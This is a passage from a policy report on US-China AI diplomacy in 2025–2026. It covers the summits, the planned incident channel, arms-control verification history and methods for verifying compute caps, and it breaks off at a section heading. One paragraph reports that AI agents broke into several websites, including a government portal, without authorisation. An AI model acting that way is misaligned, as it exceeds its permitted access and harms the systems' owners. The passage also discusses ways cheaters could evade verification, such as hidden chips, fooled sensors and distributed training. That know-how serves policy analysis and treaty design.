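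Chinese public complaints have been more about chips than about safety talks. Three days before the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the state-run Global Times (2026) that Washington should deal with the "negative factors" it had introduced. He was describing a relationship in which Washington offers cooperation and imposes new restrictions in the same week, though he did not call the safety talks a trick.

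Even a request for safety information can feed suspicion. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a study of how each government handles AI, reports that Chinese researchers want access to frontier models because they can't properly assess the safety of a system they can't use. To Washington, this can sound like a demand for sensitive technology. In 2026 Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. To Beijing, American labs can look like part of the national-security state because they cooperate closely with the US government.

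### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China also wants to found an international AI body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and Xi promoted it that November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Asia Society, which still listed WAICO as a proposal in mid-2026, expects Beijing to steer AI governance towards bodies like WAICO and the United Nations. That would affect what China wants from talks with Washington.

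Dodge and Hochberg see WAICO as a way for China to write the rules, obtain foreign technology and undercut the British and American institutes that test frontier models. They compare it to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology, which sometimes ended up helping countries' weapons programmes. They say Anthropic's Claude wrote most of their article's section on WAICO, based on a conversation with one of them.

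A headquarters in Shanghai would probably give Beijing some influence over the agenda. The organisation's rules would determine whether members had to share technology, and the United States doesn't have to join. China also has a less sinister reason to want such a body, since the United States and other governments left it out when they launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander regret that exclusion.

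### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The US government openly treats AI as a race. It called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*, and Trump often describes AI as a contest with China. The evidence on whether China is also racing is more mixed.

Alibaba's roadmap to superintelligence, which the American Enterprise Institute cited as a warning, is a company's plan, not a government's. The Chinese military has also sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, Atlantic Council analyst Kitsch Liao told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Asia Society describes Chinese military units that look for commercial breakthroughs the armed forces could use. But the American military also wants faster targeting and planning, and neither requires superintelligence.

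Other evidence suggests that Beijing cares more about putting AI to use than about racing to build superintelligence. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mainly about spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life. Chinese labs also give away models that a government expecting a decisive advantage would have good reason to keep secret. Dodge and Hochberg think China gives them away to ruin the business of the leading American companies, though that would still be commercial rivalry.

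The Chinese government does not appear to have organised a crash programme either. Asia Society found responsibility for AI scattered among regulators, planners, security services and the military, with no single body in charge of frontier models. An official Chinese safety framework, updated in September 2025, lists risks including loss of control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Sceptics can reply that such documents are easy to publish, and that a government racing in secret would publish them too.

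On this evidence, China is trying hard to catch up and to sell its AI around the world, but nobody has shown that its government is sprinting to build superintelligence. A secret programme is possible, and a company might build superintelligence without a state plan, though China's small share of the world's compute makes both harder. The uncertainty matters because the United States could cause a Chinese sprint by speeding up in the mistaken belief that one is already under way.

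### Geneva, Lima and Busan

The United States and China held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, of the White House's National Security Council, and Seth Center, of the State Department, led the American side. China's Foreign Ministry sent officials from its department for North America and Oceania. The talks lapsed after the administration changed in Washington.

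Analysts disagree about why Geneva achieved so little. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. The R Street Institute also blames China for sending diplomats instead of engineers. Asia Society blames both sides, because neither delegation came from an institution with both technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them. These accounts could all be partly true. The American team may have known more about the technology, but Chhabra and Center could not decide what American labs built or released.

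In Lima that November, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 Asia Society still considered this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The joint statement of policy included no inspections and no penalty for breaking it. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that neither country made its policy conditional on the other's, and that the negotiators settled only when and how to announce it.

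The Lima statement was easy to make because neither government wanted to let AI decide whether to use its nuclear weapons. In the games described earlier, this is the case where each side would hold back whatever the other did. The statement is therefore useful as reassurance, but it gives little evidence about whether the two could agree on a limit that either was tempted to break.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, and the White House presented the outcome as a trade agreement. Its *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) begins with Chinese commitments to halt exports of fentanyl ingredients and lift controls on rare earths. Asia Society later judged that Lima remained the only concrete understanding, which implies that Busan added nothing firm on AI.

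### Three summits in 2026

AI returned to the agenda in 2026, partly because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds hidden flaws in software. MacCarthy and Schonander call its announcement in April the turning point for efforts to restart talks. Mythos worries both governments because criminals could use a similar model against banks and power grids in either country.

The table compares how each government described the AI results of the year's three summits.

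| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models from non-state actors | The leaders agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments on AI |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", to meet next "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue", to meet next "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents" |
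| Shenzhen, November | Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions | Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to stay under human control |

The two governments published closely matching texts only in September. In May, Beijing officially announced the dialogue in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), but Washington had still issued no parallel statement weeks later, according to Asia Society. In November, the most specific American claim came from Bessent in a television interview.

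ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the September texts together. They describe the same dialogue and the same channel, differing only in the names and slightly in the date. The White House claimed that the two sides had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's Foreign Ministry replied that Beijing "respects the US side's wording" while continuing to use its own. The disagreement is harmless in a press statement, but a binding text would have to define its subject, because a limit on "super intelligence" could cover every AI product or only systems that nobody has built yet.

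After the September summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead had no reason to open its technology to others. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, he said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. He was slightly more receptive after seeing Xi on 19 November, saying that safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" would be positive, as reported in Czech in iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. When a reporter asked what minimal safeguards would be, he said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions.

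Bessent told the American channel CNBC that the leaders had agreed in Shenzhen that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). If Beijing confirmed his account, the agreement would go well beyond Lima by extending human control from nuclear weapons to other major uses of force. But VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for AI to remain under human control in general, without mentioning weapons.

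Even a written promise to keep humans "involved" would leave unclear how much control they must have. An officer with 20 seconds to approve a machine's list of targets is involved but might not be in control. Liao told VOA that commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

Vladimir Putin was also in Shenzhen and met jointly with Trump and Xi. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reported agreements on energy and nuclear risks. On AI, Putin said only that the three leaders broadly agreed that some uses of it need attention to prevent security threats.

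### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments have held at least one session of the AI dialogue. On 20 September, a few days before Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China's announcement of the session, in Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), was a single sentence at the end of a report on trade.

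It is less clear what happened to the exchange that both governments promised for November. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders' conversation on 19 November may have counted as the promised exchange. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had interpreted the White House's wording that way in September. The conversation lasted about an hour and also covered trade, Iran and Taiwan, so it can't have covered model testing in much detail. Xinhua's readout mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel.

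Neither government had announced by the time of the summit that the channel was working. On the day the leaders met, *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, in Brazil's Veja, reported that officials still had to settle the channel's details. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) had pointed out in September that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an incident meant a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end.

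An AI accident can look like an attack. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into several websites without authorisation, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would convince the other that the intrusion was not deliberate. A hotline would let them talk, but the government making the call would still need evidence that the other had reason to believe.

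Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an "action plan" for the relationship, which could include work on AI, but Xinhua mentions no AI item for Miami. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, which may be a more pressing date for the negotiators. The AI dialogue has so far taken place as part of the trade talks, so a collapse of the truce could interrupt it too.

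The talks also depend heavily on Trump and Xi. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The Geneva channel shows how easily an arrangement can disappear when one of the leaders leaves office. Opinion in Washington could also help or hinder future talks. After the summit, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, a much stronger position than Trump's.

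### Who would do the talking

Asia Society thinks bureaucracy may hold back the talks even where the leaders want progress. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, in which few officials both know how to test frontier models and have much power.

In the United States, most of the expertise is at CAISI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies voluntarily let CAISI test their models, but it can't block a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. The National Security Agency has much more influence and knows a lot about cyberattacks, but an intelligence agency is an awkward participant in talks with China. Bessent leads the dialogue because it grew out of the trade negotiations, but his small Treasury staff has little experience with AI. The R Street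 Institute objects that the Treasury shouldn't be setting technical norms, and fears that it would agree to formal limits just to have something to show at a summit.

China has a similar problem. The Foreign Ministry speaks for the country abroad but can't give orders to the security services, the economic planners or the military. The Cyberspace Administration of China approves chatbots for public release, but it concentrates on online content and data. CAISI's nearest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that appeared in February 2025. The network doesn't test models itself, though some of its members do. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would complicate any cooperation.

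Suppose an American company's AI agent got into a Chinese power company's network by accident. The developer would have records of what the agent did, and CAISI could help interpret them. The National Security Agency would know whether American intelligence was involved. Bessent would have the contacts in Beijing, but they would be trade officials, and China's police and cyber agencies would be investigating the break-in. Each government would have to bring its own people together, perhaps within hours, before it could tell the other anything useful.

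The trade talks give Asia Society's argument some support. In May the leaders also set up a Board of Trade, which held its first meeting on 13 November and is to work on US$30 billion of goods in each direction. Trade officials in both countries already knew their counterparts and had the authority to discuss tariffs. But bureaucracy explains only part of the difference. Governments can build new agencies for something they badly want, and Trump has said he doesn't want to slow American AI down.

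### How much to ask of the talks

MacCarthy and Schonander propose modest talks in which specialists from both governments meet regularly to compare ways of testing models and making them safer. The first topics would be cyberattacks, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Chip controls, access to American models and limits on open-source AI would stay off the agenda. They also want each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts, to avoid repeating the problems of the Geneva talks.

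The idea of "parallel" action comes from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. For example, if American testers found a better way to tell whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, they would explain it to their Chinese counterparts, who could use it or ignore it. Neither country would promise anything in return, so there would be no agreement to cheat on.

But secrecy would limit such an exchange. An American executive order of June 2026 created a classified test for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The test's thresholds could reveal what American hackers and defenders can do, so the United States is unlikely to share them with China. Asia Society thinks biological and nuclear risks would be easier to discuss, because neither country wants other states or terrorist groups to get help with such weapons.

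Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, wants the two governments to set up a crisis mechanism and agree on red lines. These would cover AI-enabled cyber operations, biological risks, military escalation by autonomous systems, the theft of models and their use by third parties. McGuire goes further and proposes limits on both countries' AI. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that red lines might come later, once regular contact has restored some trust, and that asking for them now would turn a useful exchange into a negotiation likely to fail.

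The disagreement is partly about how fast AI will improve. People who expect gradual progress think there is time to build trust first, but those who expect superintelligence within a few years see little point in comparing test methods while both countries keep building. Technical exchange might persuade each government that the other takes loss of control seriously and is therefore more likely to hold back. It would not reduce what a country loses if it holds back and its rival doesn't.

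For now, modest measures have a much better chance than a treaty. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the news agency AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Asia Society expects one or two years of work to produce expert channels, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures. The incident channel could be one of the first measures. Even MacCarthy and Schonander would accept a commitment to get in touch outside the regular meetings when something urgent happens, though even that would require the two governments to agree on what counts as urgent.

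## Checking compliance without exposing secrets

If the United States and China agreed to limit frontier AI, each would want evidence that the other was complying. With better evidence, restraint requires less trust, as the stag hunt showed. The simplest way to get that evidence is for each side to admit the other's inspectors, but inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also see enough to help an attacker. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off. They argue that rivals cannot make a deal when no level of inspection is both revealing enough and safe enough.

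### How inspection can rule out a deal

Coe and Vaynman use a model to explain why an honest government often won't open its bases and factories to inspectors, even though doing so could remove the fear that it is cheating in secret. People usually blame that fear for the rarity of arms control. In the model, country A worries that country B will build a new weapon. In each period, A can attack, build up its own forces or offer B a share of whatever they are disputing. B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to work on the weapon in secret.

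A deal that keeps B unarmed saves the two countries the cost of an arms race or a war, and A can pass that saving on to B as a reward. B has no reason to cheat in secret if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the saving, G is what B gains if the weapon works, and k is the cost of trying to build it. An attempt succeeds within one period with probability λ, and A detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ. The discount factor δ is the weight both countries give to the next period compared with this one. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what B can expect to gain.

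Suppose S is 1, G is 4, k is 0.1, λ is 0.2 and δ is 0.9. Cheating is then worth 0.9 × 0.2 × 4 − 0.1 = 0.62 to B, and A must detect at least 61% of unsuccessful attempts to deter it. If A's satellites and spies can detect that many, the two countries can make a deal without inspectors. If they would catch only 30%, B has to let inspectors in.

A also learns things from inspections that would help it in a war. In the same example, suppose everything in dispute is worth 10 over time, and A expects 6 from attacking while B expects 3, so avoiding war saves 1. A deal must give A at least what it could get by attacking with what the inspectors have learned, and B at least what it could get by expelling them and arming openly. If inspections catch 70% of attempts and raise A's prospects in a war from 6 to 6.2 at B's expense, a deal is still possible. If they raise A's prospects to 6.5, the two minimums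 add up to more than there is to share. Extra inspections can't solve this, because A would only learn more from them.

If inspections revealed only whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible, even if B could quickly build a decisive weapon. So the advantage to be gained from superintelligence, however large, would not by itself rule out a treaty. But this result assumes inspections can be made as close to perfect as the deal requires, which is hard to do with software.

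### Iraq and the battleships

Coe and Vaynman's main case is Iraq between the Gulf War and the 2003 American invasion. Iraq had hidden most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law happened to defect, so the United States could not rely on satellites and spies. Inspectors could have reassured it, but only by searching Saddam's palaces and questioning the Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam himself. Meanwhile, the CIA was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. It had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters.

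Recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials discussing whether the latest inspection request would endanger the regime. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to sensitive sites, which American officials took as evidence of hidden weapons.

Coe and Vaynman's conclusion that the war would not have happened without the trade-off goes further than their evidence. Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, and Washington wanted to remove Saddam as well as disarm him, so a clean report might not have satisfied it. The case does show that a government may keep inspectors out even when it has no forbidden weapons to hide. So if China refused to open a data centre, that alone would not prove it was cheating.

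Rivals can avoid the trade-off when they can observe a weapon from outside. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. The same governments also discussed limits on armies and aircraft, which they could have checked only by inspection. Britain refused inspection, partly because it would have revealed that British stocks of war material were dangerously low and shown France how little Britain could do to keep its promise to defend it.

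### When civilian and military uses look alike

Nearly every military technology has some civilian use. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) asks how easily an observer can tell the two uses apart, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy rely on the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to distinguish, and if the technology is also widely used, a close look exposes many secrets unrelated to the treaty. The paper applies these questions to 24 technologies, including those in this table.

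| | Technology with few uses | Technology used everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: several agreements | Warships: agreements with no inspections or restricted ones |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

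Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and whose inspection could expose secrets. Anti-satellite weapons are an example. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban them and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans could not find a way to show that it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections would risk exposing sensitive military and civilian information.

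A technology can also become easier to control. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known launch sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the SALT I agreement followed in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe stress that missiles and space rockets now differed in ways satellites could photograph.

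Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, because the signs of military use would lie deep in the code and because AI will be part of so many other systems. They are extrapolating, since their data cover weapons and the vehicles that carry them, not general-purpose software. Their prediction also concerns limits on military AI. If all large training runs were capped, inspectors wouldn't need to know what a run was for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1920s. A ban on making any motor vehicles would have been much easier to check than a ban on tanks, but it would have deprived the economy of cars and lorries. A cap on training runs would likewise put part of the burden on civilian users of AI.

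### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. According to the R Street Institute, the Soviet Union began its secret programme immediately after signing, and South Africa and Iraq later turned out to have cheated too.

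Much of the Soviet work on biological weapons took place in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

This kind of deception is easy in biology because the organisms are microscopic and a laboratory can use much of the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon. Many industries also use biotechnology, so a thorough inspection could expose the trade secrets of companies that have nothing to do with weapons. Vaynman and Volpe place biotechnology in the dead zone from 1953 on. The convention is their only example of an agreement reached there, and they consider it badly flawed because of its verification problems.

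In the 1990s, member states of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. The United States rejected the text in July 2001. It argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and could still expose American biodefence work and drug companies' secrets. Supporters thought even a modest chance of detection was better than none.

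R Street treats the Biological Weapons Convention as a limit that only honest countries obeyed. But the United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, so it did not disarm in return for a Soviet promise. R Street's criticism would apply more strongly to a cap on frontier AI, because American companies would be giving up something they very much want to build.

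### Inspectors who saw only what they needed

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites alone were not enough to verify compliance, because the mobile launchers could be moved at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of missile-related sites anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept such inspections either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes.

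When the talks resumed in 1985, the Americans tried to identify the minimum that inspectors needed to know. They proposed access to a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a similar way to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads instead of one, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons that the warheads gave off.

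The Soviet leadership had also changed its mind under Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985. It decided that the generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspectors might embarrass the military but would hardly affect the balance of power. Coe and Vaynman note that both sides knew some violations could still escape notice. The inspections were due to end after a set period, which limited what each side could learn about the other's bases.

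The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty by 1991, and inspections ended ten years later. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned, but did not withdraw until 2019. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank, complains that Washington tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The five years between the accusation and the withdrawal support this complaint. More inspections would not have shortened the delay, because the United States had already detected the violation.

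### How many treaties have any oversight

Few agreements provide for inspections as thorough as those in the INF Treaty. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their level of oversight and found that nearly 40% had none. By their count, the 1990s produced 17 new agreements with independent verification and the 2000s none. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor, so for the first time in decades no treaty provides for monitoring the world's two largest nuclear arsenals.

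These figures come from a two-day event in April 2026 at which about 60 professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students worked with a database at Uppsala University. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which maintains the database, confirms that its second version contains 128 agreements. But the levels of oversight are the participants' own, and some of their sorting looks wrong. They list SALT among the agreements with independent inspection, but the two superpowers checked SALT I with satellites. They also describe independent verification as the work of an outside body, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, yet the INF Treaty and START relied on the two sides' own inspectors.

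A peak in the 1990s is plausible, because START, the Chemical Weapons Convention and other large agreements with inspections date from that decade, but the exact numbers are less reliable. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* lists a forthcoming study of verification since the 19th century by Magnus Öberg and Siri Jansson, which may provide a more reliable count.

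At the same event, Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. START I scored highest, at 58.7, compared with 53.7 for the INF Treaty and 18.8 for the Biological Weapons Convention. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, with many exceptions. Treaties among many countries tended to have weaker verification even when the weapons were equally dangerous. The scores depend on weights the team chose, but the pattern suggests Washington and Beijing would find it easier to agree on strong inspections between themselves than in a treaty open to everyone.

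Tefera and colleagues think strong verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable, but this may overstate the need for trust. An analysis in War on the Rocks finds that arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones, and governments that trusted each other completely would not need inspectors. They do need to want a deal, since, as Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out, ways of sharing information safely matter only once both sides are open to one.

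### What an inspector could see of AI

The hardware would be the easiest part of a compute cap to check. Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, and a frontier data centre is large and uses a great deal of power. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody moved them. A count would reveal how much compute a country had and where, which would be useful to a rival planning sabotage, but it wouldn't reveal how any model works.

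It is much harder to see what the chips are doing. Training algorithms are code, and a trained model is a file of billions of numbers, called weights, which someone could copy to another data centre. The chips look the same whether they are training a model to design drugs or to break into power grids. Inspectors could learn more by reading the code and testing the model, but these are the secrets that AI companies guard most closely. An inspector who copied the weights would have the finished product, whereas one who studied a missile would still have to build it.

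Even with full access, inspectors might not be able to tell whether a model is dangerous. Missile inspectors could rely on physical measurements that any trained expert could repeat. Fujimoto and Benz say that AI has no equivalent, because researchers can't yet examine a model's internal workings and reach conclusions that other experts would generally accept.

### Six layers of verification

In their July 2025 working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues look for ways to check AI projects without exposing the models. The paper covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared work was what its owner claimed and look for undeclared work, including in hidden data centres. The paper proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be sufficient on its own if fully developed.

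| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | Readiness in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep protected records of their work for confidential analysis | The supplier might have tampered with the chips, and insecure chips might need replacing | Some features are common, but major technical problems remain |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Needs suitable devices and methods of analysis |
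| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar sensors estimate the total work, and a trusted computer repeats samples of what the owner declared | A cheat could design code and data to fool the check | Needs sensors, tamper-proof cases and trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Few people may know, and they may be loyal | Could start with little preparation |
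| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie convincingly | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings | Already in use |

The layers that rely on people are the closest to ready, but they may be weakest against a government determined to cheat. A Chinese engineer who spoke to American inspectors could be prosecuted for spying. The paper discusses how to protect whistleblowers from their own governments, but leaves open how effective such a programme would be.

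Like the INF sensor, hardware could check one fact without revealing much else. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a case with a second processor that would read everything going in or out. The processor could confirm that a model took less than an agreed amount of compute to train without revealing the exact figure or any details of the model. Trying to open the case would erase the secret keys that make the processor's reports believable.

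Coe and Vaynman note that a trusted third party could remove the trade-off by reporting only whether a country had complied. Iraq's experience shows why governments may doubt that such a party exists. Petrie and colleagues want the device to replace the third party, which means governments must trust whoever designs and manufactures it. They would publish the design and let all sides monitor the supply chain. They are confident that some version is feasible, though early versions might be less secure and support only simple rules.

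The same device could also enforce rules, for example by blocking training jobs above the cap. Beijing might then worry that Washington would find a way to switch off Chinese data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### How long the methods would take to prepare

The estimates in the table come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Aaron Scher also co-wrote the proposal for an "Off Switch", so he has a reason to hope verification will work, but he and Lisa Thiergart are open about how much remains to be done.

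| Method | Preparation needed |
|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | None, if governments grant access |
| Slow data links between groups of chips, to prevent large training runs | Probably minor changes to existing technology |
| Sealed processors that monitor AI chips | Less than two years to design and test one version, which engineers could then add to existing chips |
| Models that refuse to help break agreements | A few years of research for current models, and perhaps extremely difficult for future ones |
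| Most other methods | Years of research |

These periods start when serious work begins. The estimates date from November 2024, and eight months later Baker and colleagues still listed suitable network taps, sensors and tamper-proof cases among the things engineers had to design or identify. If governments don't fund this work until they have signed a treaty, they may have to rely on cameras, interviews and spies during the treaty's first years.

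Scher and Thiergart think that access can often replace missing technology. An inspector who can walk through a data centre and look at the code doesn't need a perfect sensor. But American officials found this kind of access unacceptable in the first INF talks, when they imagined Soviet inspectors in their own factories.

### Would a cheating programme look any different?

R Street objects that nobody could tell an AI programme that obeyed a treaty from one that broke it. It points out that the number of parameters in a model (the adjustable values set during training) is a poor guide to what the model can do, and that AI has no equivalent of a warship's tonnage for inspectors to measure. Supporters of a compute cap can reply that computation is a rough equivalent, since a very large training run needs many chips in a physical location for a long time.

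For example, an Nvidia H100 can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 100,000 of them would reach a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. A country with only 1,000 H100s would need nearly eight years. An inspector could therefore rule out a violation before then, provided the country had no other chips and the ones it declared were no faster than H100s.

Checking a large data centre is harder. In a year, 100,000 H100s could complete about 12 runs at the cap, so the operator would have to account for around 92% of the chips' working time before an inspector could rule out even one undeclared run of that size. In a scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, the operator would keep a register of every job, and a computer that both sides trusted would repeat a sample to check the entries. They call such a computer "a tall order", because both sides would have to believe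 that it couldn't leak either side's code.

Hidden chips would undermine the calculation. If inspectors missed a tenth of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China, and the owners could run them together efficiently, those chips could reach the cap in about six weeks. Developers are also getting better at distributed training, which spreads a single run over several data centres. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each would add up to the same 100,000, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small facilities.

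Scher and Thiergart suggest one possible answer, which is to divide chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. A group could still answer users' questions, because text requires little data, but it could not efficiently exchange the much larger updates needed for a training run shared with other groups. Inspectors would need to enter the building to check the cables, but they wouldn't have to read any code.

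Better algorithms are a more lasting problem for the cap. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given capability, a developer needs only 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for what used to take 10²⁶. Negotiators could lower the cap, but inspectors would then have to cover more and smaller data centres, including many unrelated to frontier AI. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, and Scher and Thiergart accept that a future agreement might have to cover this later work.

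The reply to R Street therefore works for a limit on the size of training runs, as long as inspectors know where nearly all the chips are and the parties keep adjusting the cap. It doesn't work for a ban on training AI for a particular purpose, because a permitted run and a forbidden one could use the same chips for the same length of time. For technologies like this, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with them instead of what they possess. Other countries could look for the effects of a forbidden cyberattack without inspecting anyone's models, though they would have no evidence until the damage was done.

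## Export controls and retaliation

A government that can't check whether its rival is holding back on AI can still try to slow the rival down. Since October 2022 the United States has cut China's access to advanced chips, and China has restricted exports of minerals that American chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. Each government calls its own measures defensive and cites the other's to justify new ones.

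### A model of action and reaction

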